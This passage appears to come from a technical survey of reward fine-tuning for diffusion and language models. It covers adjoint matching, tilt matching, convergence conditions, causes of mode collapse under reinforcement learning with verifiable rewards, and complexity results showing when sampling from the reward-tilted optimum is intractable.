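and the adjoint along a simulated path is an unbiased estimate of ∇J. Training can therefore fit u to −σᵀa, using paths from the current model. On its own this changes nothing, because the gradient of the loss equals that of the ordinary adjoint method.

The improvement comes from dropping terms. At the optimum, the average of −σᵀa given the state equals u*, so all the terms in the adjoint equation that involve u average to zero. Removing them leaves the lean adjoint ã:

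dã/dt = −(∇b)ᵀ ã, with ã(1) = −∇r(X_1)/β.

A round of training then works as follows. The program samples paths from the current model with memoryless noise, which makes the tilted distribution the correct target. It computes the reward gradient at each finished image and runs the lean adjoint backward through the base model's drift. Finally, it updates the network to reduce

½ ∫ | u(X_t, t) + σᵀã(t) |² dt,

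treating the paths and adjoints as fixed data. For a flow model, the control is u = (2/σ)(v_new − v_base), so the network being trained is just a new velocity field. The developer needs a differentiable reward, and each backward step takes one multiplication by the base network's Jacobian. The method does not need the Jacobian of the control or a stored record of the whole simulation.

The Gaussian example shows how training corrects the target. Let the base process be Brownian motion with σ = 1, and let the reward be −1.5(x − y)² with β = 1. Because the drift b is zero, the lean adjoint equals 3(X_1 − y) at every time. On the base model's paths, the average target at time 0 is −3(x − y), again four times the optimal control of −0.75(x − y). As training strengthens the control, the paths end closer to y and the average target shrinks. The control equals the average target at every state only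 at the optimum. This holds when u can be any function, and the next section considers the case where u is a network.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on a text-to-image flow model with 512 × 512 images. The reward was the ImageReward score multiplied by λ, which is the same as setting β = 1/λ. They ran each method three times, with 40,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts per run, and gave the methods roughly equal training time. In the table, text match is CLIPScore and preference is HPSv2, a human-preference model not used in training. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt. All images come from noiseless sampling.

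| Model | Text match | Preference | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary adjoint, β = 0.00008 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint matching, β = 0.001 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint matching, β = 0.00008 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint matching with the smaller β scored the same as DRaFT-1 on preference and slightly higher on text match. It lost 34% of the base model's diversity, whereas DRaFT-1 lost 52%. The larger β preserved more diversity but gave a lower preference score. The ordinary adjoint method has the same optimum as adjoint matching at the same β, so its lower scores suggest that it approaches that optimum more slowly.

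As in the face-translation experiment, training probably stopped well short of the tilted distribution. At β = 0.00008, scoring 0.01 higher on ImageReward multiplies an image's odds by e¹²⁵, so the tilted distribution would have very little diversity. In practice, λ seems to control how fast the model moves away from the base at least as much as where it ends up.

### Avoiding gradients, long simulations and large weights

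Several methods avoid some of these computations. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) extends particle weights to combinations of several models. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trains a value network with little computation, and *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) trains a fast generator of completions. *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo, 2025) and *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues, 2025) approach the target through a series of small tilts.

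| Method | What it avoids computing | Main approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Feynman–Kac correctors | Any training for the new target | Finite number of particles, estimated densities |
| Stitched value model | Predicted images and completions at each step | Mean reward in place of the log-average exponential |
| Meta flow maps | Step-by-step simulation of completions | One-step completions, and a finite number of them |
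| Tilt matching | Reward gradients and gradients through paths | Imperfect fit at each stage, carried into the next |
| Iterative tilting | Reward gradients and gradients through paths | First-order formula for each small tilt |

The correctors can target, for example, p_1/(1 + 100 p_2), which favours outputs that one model produces and another does not. Each particle carries a running log-weight and its log-density under every model. Mattar and Freedman derive the exact rate at which the log-weight should change, but it contains the divergence of each velocity field, which takes a lot of computation for images. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, they estimate the divergence from ten random directions and clip the log-densities to prevent overflow. The digits can only be judged by eye, because the target density is unknown. In two-dimensional Gaussian tests with 100,000 particles per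 model, the samples closely matched the known answer. The sampler in those tests adds no noise, so copies of a particle stay identical and the method amounts to weighting finished samples.

The stitched value model joins the early layers of an image generator, which can process noisy images, to the late layers of a reward network. A version based on CLIP, a network that scores how well images match text, took about 10 hours to train on one GPU. The stitched model predicts the mean reward because this made training more stable. As with controlled decoding, using the mean reward is an approximation that is least reliable under strong steering. With the stitched model, guidance by reward gradients ran 3.7 times faster with half the peak memory, and one fine-tuning method ran 2.3 times faster.

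A meta flow map takes a noisy image and fresh random noise, and returns a random completion in one step. An ordinary one-step generator returns the same completion every time, so it can't represent the spread of possible outcomes. With completions x_i of the current state, the program can estimate the optimal drift from the weighted average

Σ x_i exp(r(x_i)/β) / Σ exp(r(x_i)/β),

without reward gradients. If the reward is differentiable, it can instead differentiate the estimated log-desirability through the map. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one steered sample beat the best of 1,000 unsteered samples on several rewards at a fraction of the computation.

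However, the weights can still collapse at time 0, when the completions are samples from the whole base distribution. Using their weighted average to estimate the mean of the tilted distribution is the original importance-sampling problem, and it needs the same exponential number of samples. A few completions are enough for a nearly finished image because they are almost identical.

Tilt matching reduces the collapse by changing the target gradually. Let a rise from 0 to 1, and let the target at stage a be proportional to p(x) exp(a r(x)/β). With Y drawn from this target and mixed with Gaussian noise N into Y_t as before, the correct velocity changes with a at the rate

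∂v_a/∂a = (1/β) Cov( Y − N, r(Y) | Y_t = x ).

The model should therefore move more in directions that tend to be associated with higher reward. The program samples from the current model, adds noise to the samples, fits the velocity for a slightly larger a, and repeats. It needs only reward values, so the reward can be a black box. At a = 1, the exact solution is the same as that of adjoint matching with memoryless noise.

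In the normal example with s² = 10, ten equal stages each have a variance of 0.1, so 90% of the samples are effective at every stage, compared with 5 in 100,000 for a single jump. This requires each stage to sample from the correct distribution, but Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo acknowledge that fitting errors can compound from stage to stage. Small stages also do not help with an isolated high-reward output that never appears in the samples, because the model has no data from which to learn to produce it more often.

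A simple version of the update uses the covariance directly and makes a small error at each stage. Their preferred version removes this error by requiring

E[ exp(h r(Y)/β) ( v_{a+h}(x, t) − (Y − N) ) | Y_t = x ] = 0

for a step of size h, which is exact for any h. They prove that for small h its gradient estimates have no more variance than those from simply weighting the usual training loss by exp(hr/β).

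Iterative tilting is nearly the same method, with the covariance formula applied to a diffusion model's score. With N stages, the formula's error is of order 1/N² per stage, or 1/N in total if the errors merely add up. Pachebat and colleagues estimate the covariance from a single sample as the reward times the difference between that sample's score and the network's. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes the estimate, although it leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. A positive mean reward shrinks existing errors in the network's score at each stage, and a negative one enlarges them. Pachebat and colleagues tested the method only on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians.

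Tilt matching has been tested on larger problems. On a cluster of 13 particles with a known energy function, its effective sample size was 51% of the samples drawn, while the best figure reported for an earlier method was 23%. Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo also used it to fine-tune the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward.

| Model | ImageReward | Preference (HPSv2) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
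| Base model | 0.19 | 0.257 | 0.385 |
| Adjoint matching, β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.258 | 0.383 |
| Tilt matching, β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.266 | 0.338 |
| Adjoint matching, β = 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.279 | 0.336 |

The paper presents the results as competitive without the usual need to multiply the reward. But adjoint matching at β = 0.01 reached a much higher reward and preference score with the same loss of diversity. The two runs at β = 1 are more informative, because both methods then have the same target and should give the same mean reward. Their mean rewards were 0.22 and 0.45, which suggests that at least one method missed the target. In theory, as a rises, the mean reward for a prompt should grow at a rate equal to the variance of the reward divided by β. To find out which method missed, a developer could estimate that variance from ordinary samples and compare the predicted gain with the measured one.

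## When training reaches the optimum

The formula for the target is not enough to predict where training will end, as the mismatch between tilt matching and adjoint matching shows. Training reaches the target only if the problem has a single optimum, the algorithm converges to it, and the network can represent it. Researchers have proved that each condition holds in some setting, but nobody has proved all three for a large network.

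### Existence and uniqueness

If q may be any distribution, the shortfall identity shows that a unique optimum exists for every positive β, as long as Z is finite. The control problem needs further assumptions, because the control has to be a well-behaved function of the state. *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves existence and uniqueness for a broad family of penalties that includes the KL divergence. It assumes that the reward has bounded second derivatives, that the slope of the drift is bounded and changes at a limited rate, and that the noise stays between two positive bounds. The exact memoryless schedule violates the noise condition because its noise is infinite at the start and zero at the end, and a noiseless flow model violates it too. The schedule with offsets satisfies it, with σ² falling from 82 to 0.05 over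 40 steps.

Their penalty must also be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as fast as some quadratic. One of their own examples, a penalty proportional to |u|, is not strongly convex. With that penalty, the best control is infinite wherever the value function is steeper than the penalty.

Uniqueness is harder to guarantee for real samplers because they take a finite number of steps. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) models each denoising step as a Gaussian with fixed variance and lets the controller shift only its mean. The exact optimal step is the base step reweighted by desirability. This distribution usually isn't Gaussian, so a controller that can only shift the mean usually can't match it.

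Suppose a single step draws a standard normal number x, and the reward is β log cosh(3x), which grows in both directions from zero. The tilted distribution is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −3 and 3. A controller that can only shift the mean does best by shifting it to about 3 or −3, and either choice scores about 0.69β below the tilted distribution. Splitting the process into many small steps largely removes the problem, because the noise can then determine which peak a sample reaches.

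### Policy iteration and its penalty condition

Han and colleagues prove uniqueness when β is large enough. They assume a known reward, and they require the reward, the base model's score and the derivatives of both to change at limited rates. The penalty β_t may differ between steps, and at every step it must satisfy

1 − σ_t² L_{t+1} / β_t ≥ λ_t > 0.

L_{t+1} bounds the curvature of the next step's value function, or how fast its gradient can change. When the condition holds, the KL penalty curves downward faster than the value function can curve upward, so the best shift at each step is unique. In the one-step example the curvature reaches 9β, so the left side is −8 and the condition fails. If we replace the 3 in that reward with c, the condition holds exactly when c is below 1, and the tilted distribution then has only one peak.

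Their algorithm, policy iteration for fine-tuning, works backward from the last step, where the next value function is the reward itself. It treats the whole new score as the control, starts from the base score s, and repeatedly applies

u(y) ← s(y) + [ √α σ² / ((1 − α)β) ] E[ ∇V(next state under u) ],

where α is a coefficient of the noise schedule. With the correct V, each pass shrinks the distance to the optimal control by at least a factor of 1 − λ. The program then computes the value function for this step and moves on to the one before. With M passes at every step, the final error is of order (1 − λ)^M, so each extra decimal digit takes a fixed number of passes. Han and colleagues also prove that the controls and value functions stay smooth throughout, which earlier analyses had assumed.

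The penalty condition becomes severe over many steps because L compounds. Their recursion simplifies to

L_t = [ (1 + (1 − α)S)² / (αλ) ] L_{t+1} + a term from the curvature of the score,

where S is the largest slope of the score. Both S and the division by λ increase L at every step back from the end.

When the data are standard normal, we can calculate the required β exactly. In a process with 50 steps, α = 0.9 and σ² = 0.1, the score is −y, so S is 1 and the extra term vanishes. Even with λ near 1, L grows by a factor of 1.34 per step, and so by a factor of about two million over 49 steps. If β is the same at every step, the condition requires it to exceed about 780,000 times the curvature of the reward. But a direct calculation for this process shows that β equal to the reward's curvature is already enough for uniqueness.

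The bound is so loose because S measures the size of the score's slope but not its sign. The base process here pulls neighbouring states together by 5% per step, while the bound allows for a process that pushes them apart by 16%. With a penalty as strong as the theorem requires, and a reward whose slope and curvature are at most 1, fine-tuning would move the average output by only about a millionth of a standard deviation. The theorem therefore proves fast convergence, but to a model that is practically the base model. The requirement is even stricter for images, because their scores are steeper. For example, a feature with standard deviation 0.1 gives the score a slope of 100 at the end of generation.

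The experiments used a much weaker penalty, β = 0.01. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward using LoRA, which trains small additions to a frozen network. They used four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park", and took 1,000 gradient steps with ten sampled paths of 50 denoising steps each. On every prompt, the fine-tuned model scored higher than DPOK, an earlier reinforcement-learning method with a comparable computing budget.

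On the wolves prompt they also tried β = 0.1 and β = 1. The gradient shrank towards zero in all three runs, fastest with the largest β, and they present this as agreement with their theory. But a vanishing gradient shows only that the network's weights have reached a stationary point, which may not be the optimum. The smallest β, 0.01, gave the highest reward and the most accurate number of wolves, but the paper doesn't check whether it meets the penalty condition. In the Gaussian example above, it would meet the condition only if the reward's curvature were below about 0.00000001.

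The algorithm in the theorem also updates the control separately at every possible state, which no program can do for images. As a step towards real networks, Han and colleagues consider controls that are weighted sums of fixed features. If the optimal control belongs to this class and the features are well behaved, the objective has only one stationary point. They conjecture, but do not fully prove, that gradient ascent then converges at a linear rate.

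Other analyses allow for approximation from the start. *Is RL fine-tuning harder than regression?* (2025) estimates the desirability from data and uses the gradient of its logarithm as the control. Under its conditions, the shortfall in the objective shrinks at nearly the same rate as the estimation error. *Policy and Value Iteration for Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Control* (2026) bounds the KL divergence between the final policy and the optimal one in terms of the errors in solving each equation and updating each policy. These results don't require exact computation, but their bounds depend on errors whose size nobody knows for a large network.

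### One critical point among functions

For adjoint matching, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove instead that the optimal control is the only critical point of the expected loss. A control is a critical point if small changes to it at any state leave the loss unchanged to first order, with the sampled paths and adjoints held fixed.

The result is not obvious, because training uses the lean adjoint, which, as Guo and colleagues point out, is generally not the true gradient of the cost along a path. *A Schrödinger Eigenfunction Method for Long-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) explains that for the full adjoint, the result follows from the equality of gradients from the previous section.

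The proof for the lean version starts from the squared loss. If the control u can take any value at each state, every critical point of this loss satisfies u = −σᵀE[ã | X_t], where ã is the lean adjoint. The terms missing from the lean adjoint then average to zero, so the averages of the lean and full adjoints satisfy the same integral equation. That equation has only one solution, so the averages are equal. The control therefore satisfies the equation that only the optimal control satisfies.

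Training can't set a network's output separately at each state, because changing one weight changes the control at many states. A zero gradient therefore means only that the errors cancel in every direction the weights can move. The theorem does not rule out stationary points in weight space other than the optimum.

The lean adjoint can even change the solution when the class of controls is restricted. For example, for Brownian motion starting at zero with reward −1.5x² and β = 1, the optimal control is −3x/(4 − 3t), so its strength rises from 0.75 to 3 during generation. A network that can only produce u = −kx, with k constant, cannot match this control.

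| Solution | k | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted control | 0.75 rising to 3 | 0.693 |
| Best constant k | 1.61 | 0.7297 |
| Stationary point of adjoint matching | 1.67 | 0.7301 |

Adjoint matching yields a slightly worse k than directly optimising the cost would. The increase in cost is negligible here, but the theorem doesn't bound it for other restricted classes.

### When the network cannot represent the target

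Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks where a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Models trained this way often answer more accurately on a single try but give less varied answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) attributes this partly to the limits of the policy class.

With no restriction, a binary reward causes no such loss. As β falls to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative odds unchanged. The tilted distribution reaches 90% correct answers at β = 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and at β = 0.45 if it is right half the time.

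The ranking of policies changes when the filtered model lies outside the class. For two policies π and π′ with accuracies μ and μ′,

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β [ KL(π′ || p) − KL(π || p) ].

At small β, even a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large difference in divergence. A network can easily memorise one correct answer, token by token, but spreading probability correctly over all the correct answers is much harder, and for some checkers no standard language model can do it. Dymetman therefore expects small β to favour concentrated policies, but calls this a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

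His test case has sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine sequences are correct. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token from the previous token alone, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. He trained it by exact gradient ascent from the base model.

| 1/β | Entropy in nats | Most probable sequences |
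|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. Another bigram policy comes much closer to it, at a total variation distance of 0.37 instead of 0.67. But a closer policy can be much less accurate. The bigram policy that minimises KL(filtered || policy), a measure that favours covering the filtered model's outputs, is right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model.

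The restriction accounts for the loss of six of the nine correct sequences in the table, but gradient ascent lost two more that the policy class could have kept. In a bigram policy that is always correct, each middle token can follow only one first token, since otherwise the last token could not always match. Such a policy therefore covers at most three correct sequences. The best one weights its three sequences in proportion to their base probabilities. Its KL penalty is minus the logarithm of their combined base probability, which is less than the penalty for any one of them alone, so it scores higher than a single sequence at every positive β.

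Dymetman found a similar training failure without the restriction. A full model that can represent the target also collapsed at small β when training started from the base model. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

### Other explanations for lost diversity

The optimum can be narrow even when the model class is unrestricted. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse* that commonly used objectives already have optima concentrated on one kind of answer. This happens in the tilted distribution when one kind of answer has a reward advantage many times larger than β. If the rewards are equal, training to the exact optimum preserves the base model's diversity but doesn't add to it, because the odds between answers stay the same. For example, a correct answer that was 100 times rarer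 than another with the same reward remains 100 times rarer at every β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion about the same optimum. It proves that the optimum gives positive probability to every output the base model can produce, and infers that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but positive probability is a very weak form of diversity. In the three-output example from the first section, lowering β to 0.1 leaves the two outputs other than C with a combined probability of about 6 in 100 million.

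Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the expected-return objective. They study a policy that gives each outcome its own adjustable score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Under continuous gradient ascent on the average reward,

d/dt log(q_i/q_j) = q_i a_i − q_j a_j,

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the current average. Because q_i multiplies the update, the more common of two equally good outcomes grows faster.

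Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10%, and a wrong answer 60%. Solving the equation shows that when accuracy reaches 99%, the model gives A 95% of the time and B 4%. The ratio of A to B has risen from 3 to 24, although both answers earn the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues' objective contains no KL term, although they say that KL regularisation does not change the equation. Adding one replaces r_i with r_i − β log(q_i/p_i). Among policies that keep all three answers possible, the motion then stops only at the tilted distribution, where the ratio is 3 again. Returning to that distribution can be very slow. Once wrong answers are rare, the push that restores B is proportional to β and to B's current probability, so it is weakest when B has nearly disappeared. This may also be why Dymetman's full model collapsed at small β.

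Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's frequency among the current samples, so that common outcomes no longer get larger updates. With exact frequencies, training would ideally yield a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, regardless of how likely they were under the base model. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, this method found all four, while the standard method found one.

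d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe the same feedback but attribute it to the training dynamics. This seems the better description for binary rewards. Every distribution over correct answers has the same expected return, so the objective can't be what prefers one of them.

### Telling the explanations apart

d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph. Its checker reports both whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. They measured diversity as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. For a 3-billion-parameter model, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five kinds of problem. On Python problems, the number of test problems that the model solved in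 more than one way fell from 73 to as few as 22 out of 128.

All correct solutions have the same reward, so the tilted distribution would leave this measure unchanged on each problem. The decline is therefore not a property of the KL-penalised optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation that unequal rewards sharpen the odds does not fit the decline either, although it may hold for the scores of a learned reward network.

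One experiment tested the role of the policy class by storing one example of each correct solution the model found and continuing to train on all of them equally. With the same networks, this replay raised both accuracy and diversity on average across the problem types. The networks could therefore represent better and more varied policies than ordinary training had found, so the policy class was not the main limit. Replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them preserved less diversity than replaying them equally, as the feedback explanation predicts.

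d'Aliberti and colleagues also varied the strength of a KL penalty. A larger β preserved more diversity but reduced the chance of solving a problem within eight tries. On average, replay did better than the penalty at the same diversity, though the penalty did better on Python and on meal-planning problems, where the initial model was already diverse. Replay can preserve only solutions that the model finds at least once, and these experiments used small models and problems with clearly distinct solutions.

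Large commercial models also give very uniform answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 128 graph-colouring problems eight times. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. This result doesn't identify the cause, because nobody outside the company can measure the same model before reinforcement learning.

### Training as developers do it

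The convergence theorems apply to exact updates with a positive β, while language-model training usually uses sampled updates with clipping. Clipping stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction in the direction the reward favours. It does not move the optimum, because the first small step from any policy is unclipped, but it changes the path training takes, and the theorems do not cover that path.

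Small samples make the feedback worse. The ModeBench runs drew 16 answers per problem. A correct solution with probability 1% is missing from 85% of such groups, so it gets no direct reinforcement from them. These methods compare answers within a group, so the reward also provides no signal when all 16 answers are correct, which happens 85% of the time at 99% accuracy.

The KL term is often small or absent. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers that recommend dropping it for long chains of reasoning. With β = 0 and a binary reward, there is no unique optimal policy, and Han and colleagues' condition fails wherever the value function has any curvature. Which correct answers the model still produces then depends on the starting model, the random samples and when training stops.

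If β is positive, a developer can test whether training has reached the tilted distribution. If it has, the whole-answer identity behind DPO implies that two answers to the same prompt with equal rewards have the same log-ratio, log(q(x)/p(x)). Computing this ratio takes one pass through each model per answer. In the example with answers A and B, the log-ratios at 99% accuracy are 1.15 and −0.93, so the model is far from the optimum despite its high accuracy.

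## When the optimum is too hard to compute

Training can also miss the tilted distribution because no feasible computation reaches it. A simple case uses a hash function, which turns a string into a fingerprint that is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose a base model writes 256 random bits. Someone hashes a secret 256-bit string and publishes the fingerprint, and the reward is R for any string with that fingerprint and 0 for all others.

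The tilted distribution is well defined. It makes a string with the right fingerprint exp(R/β) times as likely as any string without it. If only the secret string has that fingerprint, its probability is one half when R/β is 177.4, the natural logarithm of 2^256, and almost 1 when R/β is 200. Any program that samples from the distribution when R/β is this large therefore reverses the hash.

The base model chooses each bit at random, and checking a finished string takes microseconds. The only hard part is computing the desirability of an unfinished string, which indicates whether any completion has the right fingerprint. Anyone who could compute it would recover the secret in 256 steps by always choosing the bit with the higher desirability. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) makes the general point that, for language models, exact values for partial outputs allow efficient sampling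 from the tilted distribution, but without further information the problem can be intractable.

Training does not get around this. A small network could store the secret's 256 bits, but every sample earns zero reward until one matches the secret by chance, so the network has nothing to learn from.

In a variant of the example, no efficient network can represent the optimum. Suppose the model writes a fingerprint and then a string, and is rewarded if the two match. An ordinary program can easily sample matching pairs by drawing the string first and hashing it. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that writing the fingerprint first is hard for a model that generates from left to right and sees only its previous output. To write the string, the model would have to reverse the fingerprint it has already written.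 The result holds for any one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) and for any choice of weights. A model with a hidden scratchpad could avoid the problem by choosing the string there first.

### Quadratic rewards for diffusion models

Few developers would use a hash as a reward, so it matters whether steering is easier with simpler rewards. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) study the case r(x)/β = xᵀAx + bᵀx. They assume that the developer knows the reward, that the data lie in a bounded region, and that the base model's score is exact at every noise level. Under these assumptions, sampling from the base model takes polynomial time (bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), so any further difficulty must come from the steering.

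Linear rewards turn out to be easy. Write noised data as cY + σN, where Y is a data point, N is Gaussian noise and c² + σ² = 1, so that σ now measures the share of noise. Let s_σ be the base model's score at that noise level. Tilting the data by exp(v·x) changes the score to

s*_σ(x) = v/c + s_σ( x + (σ²/c) v ).

The proof works by completing the square, which shows that multiplying a Gaussian by an exponential moves its centre without changing its width. For standard normal data, s_σ(x) is −x and the formula gives cv − x, which is the correct score for data with mean v after noising.

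Steering with a linear reward therefore needs only one call to the base network per step, at a shifted point, and no training, particles or value function. However, the shift is large early in generation. When noise makes up 99.8% of the variance, the shift is 22 times v, and a real network may never have seen such inputs in training. Moitra and colleagues leave open how score errors affect the method.

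Next, consider the reward ½|Lx|², where L extracts k linear features of x. This favours extreme values of those features, and researchers use such bonuses to steer towards rare or novel outputs. The Hubbard–Stratonovich transform, an identity from physics, turns the quadratic tilt into an average of linear ones:

exp( ½|Lx|² ) = (2π)^(−k/2) ∫ exp( z·Lx − ½|z|² ) dz.

The program draws z with probability proportional to Z(z) exp(−½|z|²), where Z(z) = E_p[exp(z·Lx)], and then samples the linear tilt with v = Lᵀz. It estimates Z(z) on a grid, moving out from zero in small steps to keep the importance weights from collapsing.

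A grid with 100 points per feature requires 100 estimates for one feature, a million for three and 10^20 for ten. Computation grows polynomially with the size of the image but exponentially with the number of features. Redrawing x and z in turn would avoid the grid, but it can get stuck. If the data form two opposite clusters, an x in the right-hand cluster tends to produce a positive z, which keeps the next x on the right.

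With many features, the problem becomes intractable. The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. If each node is labeled +1 or −1 according to its group, the number of links between the groups is a positive quadratic function of the labels. A large enough reward for that number concentrates the tilted distribution on the best divisions.

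### One negative direction is enough

Under a negative quadratic reward, the model scores highest by hitting a target instead of moving away from the centre. Moitra and colleagues prove that this can be intractable with a single feature. Their proof uses PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers w_1, …, w_d can be split into two groups with equal sums.

Let the base model assign each number to a group by a fair coin flip, x_i = +1 or −1. The coordinates are independent, so the exact scores are easy to compute. The difference between the two sums is w·x. Now take β = 1 and the reward

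r(x) = −(d + 5)(w·x)².

An equal split keeps its weight of 1. Any other split has a difference of at least 1, so its weight is at most exp(−(d + 5)). There are at most 2^d such splits, so their total weight is less than 0.005. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution produces one at least 99.5% of the time. To decide PARTITION, we draw a sample, round each coordinate to +1 or −1, and check whether the two sums are equal. The check still succeeds more than 90% of the time if the sampler makes small errors.

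A fast sampler would therefore solve PARTITION, and through it every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. NP would then be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists think this is very unlikely.

The method for positive rewards fails here because exp(−½u²) cannot be written as an average of linear tilts exp(zu) with positive weights. Any such average has a convex logarithm, but the logarithm of exp(−½u²) is concave.

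This theorem's hard cases need a matrix A with exponentially large entries, because PARTITION is hard only when the numbers are very long. When they are small, a table of reachable sums solves it quickly. For 100 numbers of 100 binary digits each, the reward can range over about 10^66 times β, far beyond any reward a developer would use. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of A. Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm unlikely but leave the question open. The MAX-CUT result holds even for algorithms that are allowed this extra time.

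### Reconstructing an image from measurements

The optimum can also be hard to compute when rewards are negative and of ordinary size, if there are many features. In posterior sampling, a program reconstructs an image x from incomplete, noisy measurements y = Mx + noise, as in medical scanning or filling in a missing region. The correct distribution is the tilted one with r(x)/β = −|Mx − y|²/(2τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the noise.

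*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can sample from the posterior in polynomial time for every base model, provided that one-way functions exist, an assumption on which nearly all of modern cryptography relies. A network of moderate size gives accurate scores for the base model in the proof, so unconditional sampling is fast.

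The construction resembles the hash example. Each data point contains a random string s and its image f(s) under a one-way function, and the measurement reveals f(s). A posterior sample then contains a string that f maps to the observed value.

In this simple version, computing the score may itself be hard at intermediate noise levels, because many different strings could have produced the same noisy point. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by encoding each bit of f(s) in a fine grid. A coordinate takes values at multiples of a small spacing if the bit is 1, and halfway between them if it is −1. Heavy noise blurs the two grids together, so the network does not need the bit. Under light noise, the network can recover s from the other coordinates and compute f(s).

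If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, posterior sampling takes time exponential in the number of measurements. This is nearly as long as it takes to draw from the base model until a sample fits the measurements. Under the same assumption, no general method can be much faster, and particle methods would need exponentially many particles.

| Reward divided by β | Exact tilted sampling | Conditions |
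|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polynomial time | Exact scores, bounded data |
| Positive quadratic, few features | Polynomial time | Cost exponential in the number of features |
| Positive quadratic, many features | Intractable unless NP is in BPP | Holds for moderate rewards |
| Negative quadratic, one feature | Intractable unless NP is in BPP | Exponentially large entries |
| Negative quadratic, many features | Intractable if one-way functions exist | Holds for moderate rewards |

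### Coverage in language models

Similar results hold for text. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li et al., 2025) takes a base model that writes random bits and requires the output to solve a knapsack problem, in which the chosen weights must add up to a given total. Checking an output only requires adding these weights, but producing a valid output is NP-hard.

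Even a length constraint can make the optimum hard to compute, because the base model's behaviour may encode a difficult problem. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes a model that writes random values for the variables of a logical formula, stops if they satisfy it, and otherwise writes one more token. The probability that it stops without the extra token is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing this fraction exactly means counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as any NP problem. Sampling can estimate the fraction well when it is not tiny.

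For reinforcement learning, the cost depends on how often the base model already produces good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this by the coverage coefficient

C = max over x of p*(x)/p(x).

C is never larger than exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the range of the reward. In the three-output example from the first section, it is 12 at β = 1 and 59 at β = 0.5. In the hash example, it approaches 2^256 as β falls.

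Foster and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of known features of the whole response. These features may be arbitrary, so the easy result for linear rewards on diffusion models does not carry over. They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples from the model that grows in proportion to C, up to a limit exponential in 1/β. In this worst case, a single hidden response earns a high reward. An algorithm can draw from the base model until that response appears, or search through possible reward functions, which takes time exponential in the number of features.

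Their algorithm nearly attains this limit. The number of reward labels it uses does not depend on C, but its computation is polynomial in C. When coverage is poor, learning therefore takes a lot of computation even if it requires little human feedback.

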